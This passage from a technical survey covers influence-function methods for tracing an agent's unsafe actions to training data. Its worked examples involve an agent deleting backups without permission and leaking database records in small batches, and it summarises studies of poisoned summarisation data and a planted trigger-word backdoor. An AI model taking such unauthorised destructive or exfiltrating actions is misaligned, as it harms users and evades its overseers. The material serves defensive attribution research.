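This cancellation removes much of the formatting problem. In the deletion example, suppose we compare the logged run with one in which the agent makes the check, leaves the file alone and writes the same formatting. The formatted-text example then scores zero, and the other three rank in the same order as they do for the behaviour rate on that task.

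*Contrastive Error Attribution for Finetuned Language Models* (Ladhak, Durmus and Hashimoto, 2022) explains why the contrast matters more for generated text than for classification. In a classifier with two labels, raising the probability of one lowers that of the other. A text generator has countless possible outputs, so a training example can raise the probability of the right answer without lowering that of the wrong one.

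They tested this on news summaries, replacing one place name with another in some of the training examples, such as London with Belfast. They then took five summaries in which the trained model made the same mistake, corrected the name in each, and searched for the altered examples. Their method trains the model for a few steps on the wrong summaries and, separately, for a few steps on the corrected ones, then compares each training example's loss under the two resulting models. A small classifier trained on the highest- and lowest-scoring examples refines the ranking. For the London–Belfast swap, the full method scored 96.4 on the area under the precision–recall curve, where 100 is a perfect ranking. Without the contrast between wrong and corrected summaries it scored 17.7, and TracIn scored 2.1.

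The method also worked on errors that nobody had planted. Ladhak and colleagues used 20 summaries of *New York Times* articles that named people who did not appear in the article to rank the training examples, then removed the top 50,000 and retrained. The share of summaries with such names fell from 18.1% to 5.2%, and overlap with the reference summaries fell slightly. Removing the 50,000 examples that TracIn ranked highest only reduced the share to 17.9%.

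### Building the safe continuation for a tool call

Ladhak and colleagues got the correct output closest to the error by editing the model's own text as little as possible. The same rule works for tool calls, but usually more than one small edit would correct the call.

- Keeping `delete_file` and changing the path to a temporary file isolates the choice of file.
- Keeping the path and changing the tool to one that archives files isolates the decision to destroy the data.
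- Replacing the call with a request for permission isolates the failure to ask.

The last of these is often closest to what a developer wants to know, but it is the hardest to match. A message to the user has a different format from a tool call, so the contrast would partly measure a preference for calling tools at all. If the agent has a tool for asking the user questions, the safe version can use it so that both continuations are tool calls.

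The safe continuation should also make sense after the history. If the agent has just written that it will remove the backups, a continuation that asks for permission contradicts that plan, and training examples that taught the agent to follow its own plans may rank highest. The investigator should then start the contrast earlier, at the sentence where the agent states the plan, and rewrite everything from there.

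When there are several reasonable ways to be safe and several to be unsafe, the target can group them:

$$f(\theta) = \log \sum_{a \in U} \pi_\theta(a \mid h) - \log \sum_{a \in S} \pi_\theta(a \mid h),$$

where $U$ is a set of unsafe continuations and $S$ a set of safe ones. Putting both the deletion tool and the command line in $U$ avoids comparing one route to deletion with the other. Within each set, the more likely continuations count for more.

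### Does the contrast find the right examples?

The most careful test so far used grammar and facts, where researchers can control what a model has seen. In *Under the Influence*, Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-2-type models on up to 5.6 billion tokens of text. For each property, such as a grammatical pattern, they trained one model on the full corpus and another on the corpus without the sentences their filters linked to that property. They then kept the pairs of correct and incorrect sentences for which only the full model preferred the correct one. The full model's preference on these pairs probably came from the removed sentences.

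They ranked training sentences by influence on the correct sentence alone, and separately by that influence minus influence on the incorrect sentence. *Precision at 10* is the share of the ten top-ranked sentences that contain the property. The baseline was BM25, a standard search method that ranks texts by the words they share with a query. The figures below are for the second ranking, using the best of three influence methods and the models trained on the most text.

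| Property | Example pair | Precision at 10 | BM25 compared with influence | Correct sentence alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Existential "there" | There are few / all cars | 86% | Worse | Close to the contrast |
| Wh-islands | Which girls ran / Which ran girls | 50% | About equal | Close to the contrast |
| Negative polarity items | I'm not playing / I'm playing anymore | 51% | Worse | Much worse than the contrast |
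| Reflexives | The boy hurt himself / herself | 30% | Better (100%) | Much worse than the contrast |
| Facts | Paris is in France / Germany | 26–35% | Worse | Close to the contrast |

For reflexives and negative polarity items (words such as "anymore" that normally need a negation), only the contrast between the two sentences separated the relevant training data from the rest. For the other three properties, most of the separation came from the correct sentence. An investigator can't easily know in advance which of these cases a tool call will resemble. The contrast is the safer default when a good safe continuation exists, because it was never much worse in these comparisons and was sometimes far better.

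BM25 scored perfectly on reflexives, but it had an advantage because the researchers identified reflexive sentences by words such as "himself", which a word search can match directly. Similarly, searching an agent's training data for `delete_file` would find every episode that calls the tool, but it wouldn't show that any of them made the unsafe deletion more likely. A word search is still a useful first comparison because it takes little compute.

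Some of the figures are rough. In a hand-checked sample, the filter for wh-islands found only 62% of the real cases, and only 62% of what it found was correct. Length also affected the results, because a summed log-probability favours shorter text and "himself" took two tokens where the other reflexives took one. When the researchers divided the sum by length, different pairs passed the selection. With the same influence method, precision rose from 30% to 46% for reflexives but fell from 51% to 28% for negative polarity items, where only eight pairs were left. For tool calls, this is a reason to prefer safe and unsafe continuations with the same number of tokens.

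Precision at 10 also counts every top-ranked sentence without the property as a miss, which may be too strict. In *Where's the Indirect Evidence?*, Dai, Zhou and colleagues (2026) ranked sentences from Wikipedia by their influence on small language models' preference for grammatical sentences, covering 15 grammatical phenomena. They set aside every sentence that showed the phenomenon itself, removed the 60,000 most influential remaining sentences, and retrained. For all 15 phenomena, accuracy fell further than after removing random sentences of the same length and similar word frequency, with a median difference of about 12 percentage points. Removing sentences chosen by BM25 also lowered accuracy less than removing the influential ones. Examples in which nothing gets deleted may likewise contribute to an unsafe deletion, so an investigator who discards them as noise could miss real causes.

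Dai and colleagues used $-\log\sigma(m)$ as their target instead of the plain contrast $m$, which is the log-probability of the grammatical sentence minus that of the ungrammatical one. The gradient of this target carries the factor $\sigma(-m)$, so it gives most weight to pairs where the model's preference is weak or wrong. That suits a study of how preferences form. For an unsafe action that the model strongly prefers, however, this target would bring saturation back, because the factor is below 0.01 at a margin of 5 in favour of the unsafe action.

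### Scoring tokens inside the training data

Besides choosing which tokens of the logged episode go into the target, we can also ask which tokens of a training example are responsible for the behaviour. The training loss is a sum over tokens, so the influence score splits into one term for each token of the training example. This is useful when the example is itself a long episode and the model learned the unsafe behaviour from only one step in it.

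In *IF-GUIDE*, Coalson, Bae and colleagues (2025) first tried to make language models less toxic using the default log-probability target. They trained a 160-million-parameter model on a billion tokens of web text, averaged the target over many toxic completions, removed the highest-scoring training documents and retrained. Removing up to 10% of the data lowered toxicity by at most 10%. Removing half lowered toxicity by 33% but made the model clearly worse at predicting ordinary text. High-scoring documents often contained common, harmless tokens such as punctuation and "the".

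They then changed the target to a contrast between toxic and non-toxic completions, and scored each training token separately. If $\bar g_{\text{tox}}$ and $\bar g_{\text{safe}}$ are the average log-probability gradients for the two sets of completions, the score of token $j$ in document $i$ is

$$S_{ij} = (\bar g_{\text{tox}} - \bar g_{\text{safe}})^{\top} H^{-1}\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(x_{ij} \mid x_{i,<j}).$$

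This contrast is looser than a matched pair because the toxic and safe completions can differ in topic and style as well as in toxicity.

Picking the top-scoring tokens directly did not work well. Coalson and colleagues instead took tokens in the top 1% of scores, started with documents that had many of them, included the neighbouring tokens, and stopped at 2% of the training data. During training they penalised the model for predicting these tokens, where ordinary training would have rewarded it. They measured toxicity by generating 25 completions for each prompt and counting the prompts with at least one toxic completion. These are the results for a model with a billion parameters:

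| Training data | Prompts with a toxic completion | Perplexity on ordinary text (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 59.1% | 18.7 |
| Toxic documents filtered out by a classifier | 35.7% | 18.6 |
| Selected tokens penalised | 6.5% | 22.2 |

The reduction is large, but it does not show how much the contrast target contributed, because the method also changed the scoring, the selection and the training objective. Penalising a token is also a stronger intervention than deleting it. The same classifier chose the toxic completions and measured the result. With another classifier, which looks for implied toxicity such as stereotyping, the share of prompts fell from 56.3% to 23.0%, a smaller but still substantial drop.

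Applying the penalty while fine-tuning an existing model cut toxicity by a similar amount with almost no loss of fluency. The model that computes the scores can also be much smaller than the one being trained. Scoring a billion tokens on one high-end chip took 145 hours with a billion-parameter model and 7.5 hours with the 160-million-parameter model and some speed-ups, and the resulting toxicity was about the same.

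*Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization* (2026) also scores individual training tokens. It compares each token's log-probability under two updated copies of the model and highlights the tokens whose log-probabilities differ most. For a factual output, the highlighted text included a phrase about the city of Rome. For an output in a particular style, it included first-person narration. The method takes the absolute difference, so it doesn't distinguish tokens that supported the output from tokens that worked against it. This is enough to explain what a training example has in common with an output, but a developer who wants to remove the causes of an unsafe act also needs the sign of the difference.

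Extending this measure from toxicity to agents would need some care. A slur is objectionable almost wherever it appears, so penalising the token does little harm. But the tokens in `delete_file` are harmless in most episodes, and an agent that learned to avoid them couldn't clean up disks. Token scores could still help an investigator find the relevant step in a long training episode.

### When this target fits

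The log-probability of selected tokens suits a short act that the investigator can locate in the log, when the question is what led the agent to act that way at that moment. Examples are adding a flag that overwrites a colleague's work and sending a file to the wrong address. Each act takes a few tokens and has an obvious safe version with nearly the same text, so it is easy to build a contrast between the two.

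The log-probability of selected tokens is a poor fit when no single step looks wrong. An agent might copy confidential records out of a database in small batches, each acceptable alone. The investigator could then capture the act only by selecting most of the tokens the agent wrote.

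## Likelihood of the whole episode

When no single step looks wrong, an investigator can put every token the agent wrote into the target. For the agent that leaks a database in small batches, this covers all the batches, so no one has to decide which one made the behaviour unsafe.

### What goes into the sum

Let $x_1, \dots, x_n$ be all the tokens in the log, and let $m_i$ be 1 if the agent wrote token $i$ and 0 otherwise. The target is

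$$f(\theta) = \sum_{i=1}^{n} m_i \,\log \pi_\theta(x_i \mid x_{<i}).$$

The log-likelihood of the logged episode is summed over the agent's reasoning, tool calls and messages to the user, but not over the system prompt, the user's messages or the tools' responses. Computing it takes one pass of the recorded text through the model.

Masking removes only the terms for predicting the masked text, which stays in the context. The probability the model assigns to `delete_file` still depends on the file listing, so the gradient of that probability runs back through the model's processing of the listing. Training data that taught the agent to read file listings can therefore still score highly.

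If those terms stay in, they can easily outweigh the rest, because tools often return far more text than the agent writes. Suppose the log of the unauthorised deletion also contained a file listing of twenty tokens, each with a probability of 0.6, that all share a separate parameter. Each token adds 0.4 to the target's gradient on that parameter, for a total of 8.0. A training example full of file listings, with a gradient of 2.0 on the same parameter, would then score 16, four times the score of the formatted text that ranked first without the listing.

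The gradient of this target is the direction in which one step of fine-tuning on the log would move the model, so it includes whatever the model would wrongly learn from unmasked tool output. *Can Compact Language Models Search Like Agents?* (2025) warns that gradients on retrieved text teach a search agent to generate documents instead of when and how to search. *Search-R1* (2025) reports steadier training and better results when retrieved text is masked, for search agents built on models of 3 and 7 billion parameters. The loss from removing the mask was fairly small in *ZeroSearch* (2025), where a 3-billion-parameter model averaged 36.07 over seven question-answering benchmarks with the mask and 34.53 without it, with identical scores on two of the seven. A ranking may suffer more than a trained model does, because the reward in reinforcement learning keeps pulling the model back towards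 useful behaviour and nothing similar corrects an influence score.

*What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to reinforcement learning for language models, advises building the mask segment by segment while recording the episode. It also recommends having the software check that the mask is as long as the token list, contains only zeros and ones, and is not all zeros. A mask shifted by one place, which is a common mistake, would pass all three checks. A language model predicts each token from the position before it, so the code has to line the mask up with the predicted tokens. If it doesn't, the target includes the first token of every tool response and drops the first token of every action that follows one. For a bare tool call, that first token usually carries most of the signal.

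The mask cannot remove text that the agent copied, because the agent wrote those tokens. If the agent pastes a 300-token error message into its report, those tokens will raise the scores of training examples that taught it to copy accurately.

The training examples also need the right mask, because the influence formula uses the gradient of the loss that training minimised. If fine-tuning ignored tool responses, an attribution run that includes them scores updates that never took place. Nautiyal guarded against this by using the same code for the training loss and the attribution gradients. Pretraining documents need no such mask, because the model learned from every token.

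### Length on both sides of the formula

Dividing the target by its length doesn't change the ranking for one episode but can change it for several, as the deletion example showed. With several episodes, the investigator also has to decide which tokens to count. *PiCA* (2026), a method for training search agents, divides by the number of tokens the model wrote. Attribution should do the same, so that the size of the files an agent opens doesn't affect an episode's weight. Suppose the agent wrote 200 tokens in each of two failing episodes, but in one it also opened a 5,000-token file. Dividing by the full length of the record would give the episode without the file 26 times the weight of the other.

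There are two reasonable ways to average log-probability per token across episodes. One is to divide each episode's total log-probability by its own token count and then average the results, which weights every episode equally. The other is to add up the log-probabilities from all episodes and divide once by the total token count. This weights every token equally, so a 3,000-token episode counts ten times as much as a 300-token episode in which the agent did the same damage. Equal weight per episode is usually closer to what an investigator means when asking how an agent fails, though it makes each token of a very short episode count heavily.

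The lengths of the training examples can also change the ranking, even for a single logged episode. Suppose the formatted text, example C, has ten tokens with a gradient of 0.2 each, and the check-skipping example, A, has one token with a gradient of 0.9. If training summed the loss over each example's tokens, C scores 4.0 and A scores 0.81. If training averaged the loss instead, C's gradient is a tenth as large, so its score falls to 0.4 and A ranks first. The right version is whichever one the training run used.

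Some methods avoid the issue by using the cosine of the two gradients, which ignores their size. Kim and colleagues explain that LESS does this to stop long answers from dominating, but they also cite a finding that the size of its influence scores still varies with completion length. A cosine also doesn't estimate the effect of adding or removing an example, because an example that barely moved the model can have the same cosine as one that moved it a lot. Nor does using the cosine solve the formatting problem. In the deletion example, C has a cosine of 0.91 with the whole-episode target and A has 0.41, so C still ranks first, though its lead over A shrinks from about five to one to about two to one.

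### Why the act gets lost

An example's score for the whole episode is the sum of its scores for the individual tokens, so thousands of small scores can outweigh a few large ones. Suppose an episode has five tokens that carry the act and 2,000 routine ones. A training example that taught the act might score 0.2 on each of the five, for a total of 1.0. What the routine tokens add depends on whether their scores agree in sign. If an unrelated training example scores 0.01 on each, with signs that vary at random, the total will typically be around $0.01 \times \sqrt{2000} \approx 0.45$, and the example that taught the act would still stand out. If the unrelated example is written in the same format as the log, the small scores mostly have the same sign and their total can approach 20, far above 1.0.

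The episode's length is only part of the problem. The tokens that distort the result are the ones that push it in a consistent direction, such as those that lay out the tool calls or open each step with a plan.

Saturation limits how much nearly certain formatting tokens can distort the scores. In the deletion example, each formatting token had a probability of 0.8. If it had been 0.99, with C's own gradient unchanged, the ten tokens would have given C a score of only 0.2, and it would have taken 41 of them to lift C above A. A well-trained agent's closing brackets may therefore matter very little, but the fluent text between them matters more. Where the agent could have phrased its reasoning in several ways, each word has a middling probability and a sizeable gradient, so all of these words will add to the scores of examples that taught the agent its style.

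A step's contribution also depends little on its consequences. Skipping the check counts heavily because it was unlikely, and it would have counted just as much if it had changed nothing afterwards. An unusual greeting at the start of the episode would produce just as large a gradient, and the training examples behind it would rank alongside those behind the skipped check.

### Evidence from chat and question-answering data

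*Detecting and Filtering Unsafe Training Data via Data Attribution with Denoised Representation* identifies this dilution in ordinary text. It studies methods that use a handful of unsafe examples to search the training data for similar ones, comparing either gradients or hidden states (the model's internal activations). An unsafe text contains *critical* tokens that make it unsafe and *neutral* tokens, such as stop words and harmless facts, that it needs to be fluent. The neutral tokens add noise to the representation of the whole text. The paper's method, Denoised Representation Attribution, reduces this noise in both the unsafe examples and the training data before comparing them. It significantly improved the attribution methods on two tasks, filtering out jailbreaks (prompts designed to get past a model's safety training) and detecting gender bias. It also outperformed the leading alternatives,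 most of which use moderation classifiers.

Cleaning both the log and the training episodes makes sense for agents too, since one bad step is as diluted in a training episode as it is in the log. But these tasks reward methods that find unsafe text. An agent may have learned to delete files by training on thousands of harmless clean-up jobs, in which nothing would look critical.

Kim and colleagues give the best evidence on format. They found that gradients align by answer format and hardly at all by task. They left the model's input and output vocabulary tables out of the gradients, so the alignment cannot come from answers that share words. Format also mattered more than task in eight models from four families, with between 1 and 13 billion parameters. This pattern appeared early in pretraining and remained after instruction tuning. As a baseline, they used the 280 pairs of datasets that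 shared neither a task nor a class of format. The average cosine for these pairs was −0.001, far below the figure for pairs with the same format.

LESS also selected disproportionately many answers in the target benchmark's format when that format was not a single letter. Step-by-step answers were 2.4 times as common in the selection as in the pool when the benchmark used them, and short answers were 1.9 times as common when the benchmark used those. Kim and colleagues also point to earlier work in which a gradient search for data resembling harmful examples returned lists, bullet points and maths questions.

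This result is worrying because an agent's log is full of lists and structured tool calls, but the experiments did not involve agents. The only structured format they tested was JSON, a standard way of writing data as labelled fields that many tool calls use. Kowal and colleagues cite single-query attribution's reliance on syntactic similarity as one reason for using concept directions.

The investigator can check for this problem with little extra work by computing the same target for a harmless episode in which the agent used the same tools, then comparing the two rankings. If the same examples rank highest in both, they probably explain how the agent writes and explain little about the deletion. Subtracting one target from the other would give a rough version of a contrast target.

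### BehaviorTrace: tracing a planted behaviour

Nautiyal's experiment, published with its code as BehaviorTrace, is the closest test so far on a language model trained by reinforcement learning. Nautiyal taught a 1.5-billion-parameter chat model to link two nonsense words, producing "QZXBT" whenever a prompt contained "frobnitz". Training began with 200 supervised steps on ten examples of the pairing, followed by 1,000 steps of GRPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm. GRPO has the model write several responses to each prompt, here four, then makes those that score above the group's average more likely and those that score below it less likely. During the first 200 GRPO steps, about half of the responses were eligible for a large bonus if they contained QZXBT. The responses that received the bonus are the known cause that an attribution method should find.

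Retraining supports the claim that the rewarded responses were the cause. In an earlier, closely matched version of the experiment, Nautiyal removed those responses and trained again. The share of 20 test prompts that produced QZXBT fell by 0.35, 0.15 and 0.30 on three random seeds. Removing the same number of other responses, chosen at random, changed nothing. That version gave the bonus throughout training, so it is not an exact check on the main experiment.

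Nautiyal first computed one gradient for each training step and ranked the steps by how similar their gradients were to a target built from the trigger word. The scores below give each ranking's precision, which is the share of its top N responses that had received the bonus, where N is the total number of responses that had received it.

| Ranking method | Seed 0 | Seed 1 | Seed 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
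| Cosine with the trigger target | 0.404 | 0.383 | 0.421 |
| Simplified TRAK | 0.399 | 0.384 | 0.415 |
| TracIn | 0.402 | 0.392 | 0.413 |
| Gradient size alone, no target | 0.422 | 0.396 | 0.385 |
| Chance | 0.094 | 0.094 | 0.086 |
| Best possible with one gradient per step | 0.582 | 0.572 | 0.551 |

Gradient size did well because of how GRPO works. If all the responses in a group earn the same reward, none is above average and the group contributes no gradient. The bonus created differences in reward, so the steps in which Nautiyal gave it tended to have large gradients. When Nautiyal compared only early steps with a non-zero gradient, every method, including a random ordering, came within about 0.03 of chance. The methods had identified the steps in which the model learned something, but they could not isolate the responses that taught it the trigger, and had little chance of doing so with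 one gradient for all the responses in a step.

Nautiyal then computed a separate gradient for each response. The training logs had kept only hashes of the text, so Nautiyal used new responses from a checkpoint saved at step 100. Each method's score was how often it ranked a response containing QZXBT above one from the same group without it. Guessing would score 0.5.

By step 100, between 82% and 93% of the responses contained QZXBT, so a response without it was unusual for this model and had a low probability. Ranking responses by fluency, measured as average log-probability per token, did at least as well as every gradient method. On seed 2, fluency scored 0.724, gradient size 0.721 and the cosine method 0.669. Fluency is the whole-episode log-likelihood divided by the episode's length. If an agent already shows a behaviour most of the time, a high likelihood may only mean that the episode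 is typical of the agent.

To control for fluency, Nautiyal used a contrast target made of two identical sentences, one with the trigger word and one with a neutral word, and statistically removed whatever part of each score fluency could predict. These are the results after both steps:

| Ranking method | Seed 0 | Seed 1 | Seed 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cosine with the contrast target | 0.486 | 0.624 | 0.629 |
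| The same, with newly generated responses | 0.446 | 0.526 | not run |
| Gradient size alone | 0.726 | 0.524 | 0.737 |

On seed 0 only gradient size worked, on seed 1 only the cosine method did, and on seed 2 both did. On seed 1, the cosine method fell to roughly chance when tested on new responses from the same model. Nautiyal had decided in advance that success meant clearly beating both chance and gradient size, and no seed met that standard. An investigator who ran only seed 1, with only the first set of responses, could easily have reported that the method works.

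One result did hold on all three seeds. Nautiyal compared the gradient of the trigger word's tokens alone with two targets. The cosines were 0.230, 0.114 and 0.295 with a target built from places where the model itself had written QZXBT, and −0.027, 0.002 and −0.111 with a target built by inserting QZXBT at the start of a reply. Some of the agreement with the first target is unsurprising, since both gradients come from the same word. But the second target also uses that word and shows no alignment, so the context must matter a great deal.

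The dilution in this experiment was on the training side. Nautiyal's targets covered only the trigger, while the gradients of the training responses covered everything the model wrote. A whole-episode target, which the experiment did not test, should be diluted in the same way, because it makes no difference to a product or cosine of two gradients which one contains the filler. Using whole episodes on both sides would probably be worse.

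It is hard to say how far the results carry over to a larger agent. Nautiyal tested one small model, one training algorithm and one planted word, in single replies with no tools. The link between gradient size and the bonus depends on how GRPO scales its rewards, so it may not appear with other algorithms. Nautiyal tested only the cosine method response by response. A plain text search for QZXBT would have found nearly all the right responses, which is rarely possible with real unsafe behaviour.

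The controls are useful for any target. A ranking should do better than rankings based on gradient size or fluency, and it should stay much the same with a new seed and newly generated text. The software also has to cover the parameters involved. An early version of BehaviorTrace kept only the first 65,536 parameters of each gradient, which held the entries for about 43 words or word pieces. The trigger was not among them, so no method could have found it.

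### The case for using it anyway

Unlike the likelihood of a narrow span, the whole-episode likelihood doesn't require the investigator to decide which step mattered. That decision can be very hard. Chen and colleagues treat it as a research problem of its own, in which a method has to rank every earlier component of the episode, including user messages, retrieved documents and the agent's memory, by how much it contributed to the act. An investigator who marks the wrong span will rank the training data by its influence on the wrong step.

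Measuring the likelihood of the whole episode can also identify the training data behind early choices, such as the example that taught the agent to skip the check. An investigator who can recognise formatting examples and set them aside would find that example next.

Adding up scores across tokens becomes an advantage when the behaviour is spread over many steps. If the agent copies records out of a database in forty small batches, a training example might score only 0.05 on each call. That is too small to distinguish from noise on a single call, but the scores add up to 2.0 over the episode because they have the same sign. Small scores for formatting add up for the same reason.

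The target also uses only text the agent wrote, in its original context. The BehaviorTrace results suggest that this is an advantage, because the artificially placed trigger gave a useless target even though the word was correct. A hand-written safe continuation in a contrast target could have the same problem.

An investigator can keep most of these advantages and remove some of the noise by scoring each step's action separately before adding up the scores. An episode of twenty steps then gives each training example twenty scores, which requires twenty target gradients but no extra gradients for the training examples. An example that scores about equally at every step has probably taught the agent its general style. An example that scores only at step 4 is a reason to read that step closely, even if nobody had suspected it. In the deletion example, the breakdown would show that A's whole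 score comes from the skipped check. Formatting within a step still affects the score, so a step that stands out needs its own contrast target.

The other remedy is to average over many failing episodes sampled from the model. The formatted text scored so highly partly because the target was one particular episode, in which the agent happened to get all ten formatting tokens right. Averaging cancels this effect because it turns the target into a measure of how often the agent fails.

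## How often the agent does it: expected behaviour over sampled episodes

The *behaviour rate* is the probability that the agent commits the unsafe act during an episode when it runs freely on a task, whatever steps it takes and however it words its reasoning.

### From a verdict to a gradient

A *judge*, which may be a person, a program or a model, reads a finished episode $\tau$ and gives a verdict $V(\tau)$ of 1 if the episode contains the act and 0 if it does not. The behaviour rate is the average verdict over episodes sampled from the model:

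$$J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{\tau \sim p_\theta}[V(\tau)] = \sum_\tau p_\theta(\tau)\,V(\tau).$$

Estimating $J$ only takes running the agent many times and counting the failures. The influence formula needs the gradient of $J$, however, and backpropagation cannot pass through a yes-or-no verdict, a file server's response or the random choice of each token. Reinforcement learning has a standard way round this, which *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization* (2026) credits to Williams (1992):

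$$\begin{aligned}
\nabla_\theta J &= \sum_\tau V(\tau)\,\nabla_\theta p_\theta(\tau) \\
&= \sum_\tau V(\tau)\,p_\theta(\tau)\,\nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(\tau) \\
&= \mathbb{E}_{\tau \sim p_\theta}\bigl[V(\tau)\,\nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(\tau)\bigr] \\
&= \mathbb{E}_{\tau \sim p_\theta}\Bigl[V(\tau)\sum_{t} \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid h_t)\Bigr].
\end{aligned}$$

In the first line, only the probability of an episode changes with $\theta$, because the verdict on a given text is fixed. The second line uses $\nabla \log p = \nabla p / p$. The third line rewrites the sum as an average over sampled episodes. In the last line, the environment's terms drop out, as they did for a single episode. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) goes through the same steps for language models.

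Only the agent's own log-probabilities still have to be differentiated, so the judge can be a script that checks whether the file still exists. The derivation requires the judge to stay fixed when the agent changes. If the agent's own model gives the verdicts, and retraining would change those too, the gradient has another term that the derivation's last line omits.

The investigator samples $n$ episodes, computes the whole-episode gradient for each one that contains the unsafe act, adds these gradients up and divides by $n$. Episodes without the act contribute zero and need no backward pass. The result is a single gradient, so searching the training data with it takes no more compute than searching with the gradient of one logged episode.

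### Why failing episodes are enough

Dividing the gradient by $J$ gives

$$\nabla_\theta \log J = \frac{\nabla_\theta J}{J} = \sum_\tau \frac{p_\theta(\tau)V(\tau)}{J}\,\nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(\tau) = \mathbb{E}\bigl[\nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(\tau) \mid V(\tau)=1\bigr].$$

The fraction in the middle is the probability of episode $\tau$ among failing episodes. The gradient of $\log J$ is therefore the average whole-episode log-likelihood gradient over failing episodes sampled from the model. Since $J$ is the same positive number for every training example, ranking them by this average gives the same order as ranking them by the behaviour rate.

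The deletion example confirms this. Five sixths of the deletions follow a skipped check, where the gradient on the skipping parameter is 0.9. The other sixth follow a completed check, where the gradient is −0.1. The weighted average is 0.733, which matches $0.0792/0.108$ from differentiating the rate directly.

On the formatting parameter, each correct token contributes 0.2 and each wrong one −0.8. The agent gets 80% of these tokens right whether or not it deletes the file, so the average is $0.8 \times 0.2 - 0.2 \times 0.8 = 0$. Example C, the formatted text, therefore scores zero, compared with 4.0 on the single logged episode.

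This cancellation is general. For an action sampled from the policy in a given history,

$$\mathbb{E}\bigl[\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a \mid h)\bigr] = \sum_a \nabla_\theta \pi_\theta(a \mid h) = \nabla_\theta 1 = 0,$$

so any choice with no bearing on the verdict averages out.

The identity does not hold if the investigator keeps only the agent's most striking failures, or computes log-probabilities at a different temperature from the one used to sample the episodes. It also does not hold if the investigator divides each episode's log-likelihood by the episode's length, because that gives the gradient of something other than the behaviour rate.

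A real agent's formatting usually does affect the verdict, because a malformed tool call deletes nothing. Training data that taught the agent to write valid calls then raises the deletion rate, so its positive score is correct. More generally, anything that makes the agent more competent can make it more capable of the unsafe act. To set competence aside, a developer can average the gradients over unsafe episodes and subtract the average over episodes that complete the task safely. The difference is the gradient of the log of the ratio of the unsafe rate to the safe completion rate, so examples that raise both rates by the same proportion score zero.

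### How many episodes it takes

The formatting terms cancel only on average. In one failing episode, C's score has a standard deviation of $2 \times \sqrt{10 \times 0.8 \times 0.2} = 2.53$, and with $m$ failing episodes this falls to $2.53/\sqrt{m}$. Example A, which taught the agent to skip checks, has a true score of $0.733 \times 0.9 = 0.66$. The table gives the number of episodes needed to reduce the standard deviation of C's score to half the true score of each of the other examples.

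| Example | True score | Failing episodes | Episodes in all |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: skips checks | 0.66 | 59 | 550 |
| D: deletes after checking | 0.16 | 1,000 | 9,300 |
| B: deletes after skipping | 0.008 | 370,000 | 3.4 million |

With 59 failing episodes, C still outranks A about one time in forty. It is practical here to find the main cause but not the minor ones.

A real training set makes this worse because it contains many irrelevant examples. Among 100,000 examples as noisy as C, with independent errors, the largest spurious score would typically be more than four standard deviations above zero. Just bringing that score down to A's level would take about 280 failing episodes.

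The investigator can remove some of the noise without running extra episodes. Once the agent has deleted the file, nothing it writes can change the verdict, so the later terms average to zero and can be dropped. If half of the formatting tokens came after the deletion, this would halve the number of episodes needed. The investigator can also weight each action by its *advantage*, which is how much it raised or lowered the expected verdict compared with the agent's usual choice at that point. Perfect advantages would give every formatting token a weight of zero, but they have to be estimated, and errors can distort the ranking.

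### CUPID: tracing a robot's success to demonstrations

The fullest test of this kind of target comes from robotics, where Agia and colleagues studied robots that learn by imitating human demonstrations. Every demonstration completes its task, but the trained policy may still fail, and the training loss does not show which demonstrations caused the failure.

CUPID starts from the *action influence*, which is the ordinary influence of one demonstrated action $a$ in state $s$ on the log-probability of one action $a'$ that the robot took in state $s'$:

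$$\Psi_a\bigl((s',a'),(s,a)\bigr) = -\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a' \mid s')^{\top} H^{-1}\,\nabla_\theta \ell(s,a;\theta),$$

where $\ell$ is the training loss on one demonstrated action. By itself this only traces what the robot did, without regard to whether it worked. The *performance influence* of a whole demonstration $\xi$ is the rate at which the policy's expected return changes as that demonstration gets more weight. Proposition 1 of the paper connects the two:

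$$\Psi_\pi(\xi) = \mathbb{E}_{\tau \sim p_\theta}\left[\frac{R(\tau)}{T}\sum_{(s',a') \in \tau}\;\sum_{(s,a) \in \xi}\Psi_a\bigl((s',a'),(s,a)\bigr)\right].$$

Here $R(\tau)$ is 1 for success and −1 for failure, and $T$ is the length of an episode. The proof inserts the log-derivative identity into the influence formula. It assumes that training has reached a minimum of the loss where the Hessian is invertible. The factor $1/T$ appears because the paper first assumes all demonstrations are equally long and averages the loss over their steps. A second version, for demonstrations of different lengths, uses sums instead of averages.

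To apply the formula, Agia and colleagues run the trained robot repeatedly and record whether each run succeeds. To score a demonstration, they compute the action influence of each of its actions on each action in a run, add these up, multiply the sum by the run's return, and average over the runs. They then remove the lowest-scoring demonstrations, or add the highest-scoring ones from a new batch, and train again.

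In the TuckBox task, a robot arm has to tuck a recycling bin under a shelf. Of the 120 demonstrations, 80 slide the bin and 40 pick it up first. The researchers then made sliding unreliable by changing the bin's weight distribution, which the robot could not see. The original policy always slid the bin and failed every time. With training data chosen by CUPID, the policy succeeded 84–88% of the time.

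In the Bookshelf task, the robot has to pull out a book, and it must pull upwards if another book is lying on top. Most demonstrations with a white background showed a book with nothing on top, so the robot learned to pull sideways whenever the background was white. Choosing data with CUPID raised success from 44% to 84%. A rival method, which trained a classifier to tell successful runs from failed ones, seems to have attributed the failures to the stacked book, which was present when the robot failed, rather than to the white background that had misled it. An investigator who looks for whatever distinguishes unsafe episodes from safe ones could make the same mistake. Each success rate in these two tasks comes from only 25 runs, but the improvements are too large to be plausibly due to chance.

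The data that people rated highest did not produce the best policies. On simulated tasks with graded demonstrations, a method designed to find high-quality data selected the best-rated sets, but policies trained on CUPID's selections performed as well or better. Combining CUPID with a quality score improved results further on those tasks. On TuckBox and Bookshelf, adding the quality score hurt performance because the smoother motion scored higher but was the one that failed.

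### Why 25 to 100 runs were enough for the robots

Agia and colleagues repeated the selection using 1 to 100 runs. The results settled at 25 to 50 runs on the two easier simulated tasks and at 50 to 100 on the hardest. They point out that choosing data only requires ranking helpful demonstrations above harmful ones, which takes fewer runs than measuring each demonstration's influence precisely. They also had only a few hundred demonstrations to rank.

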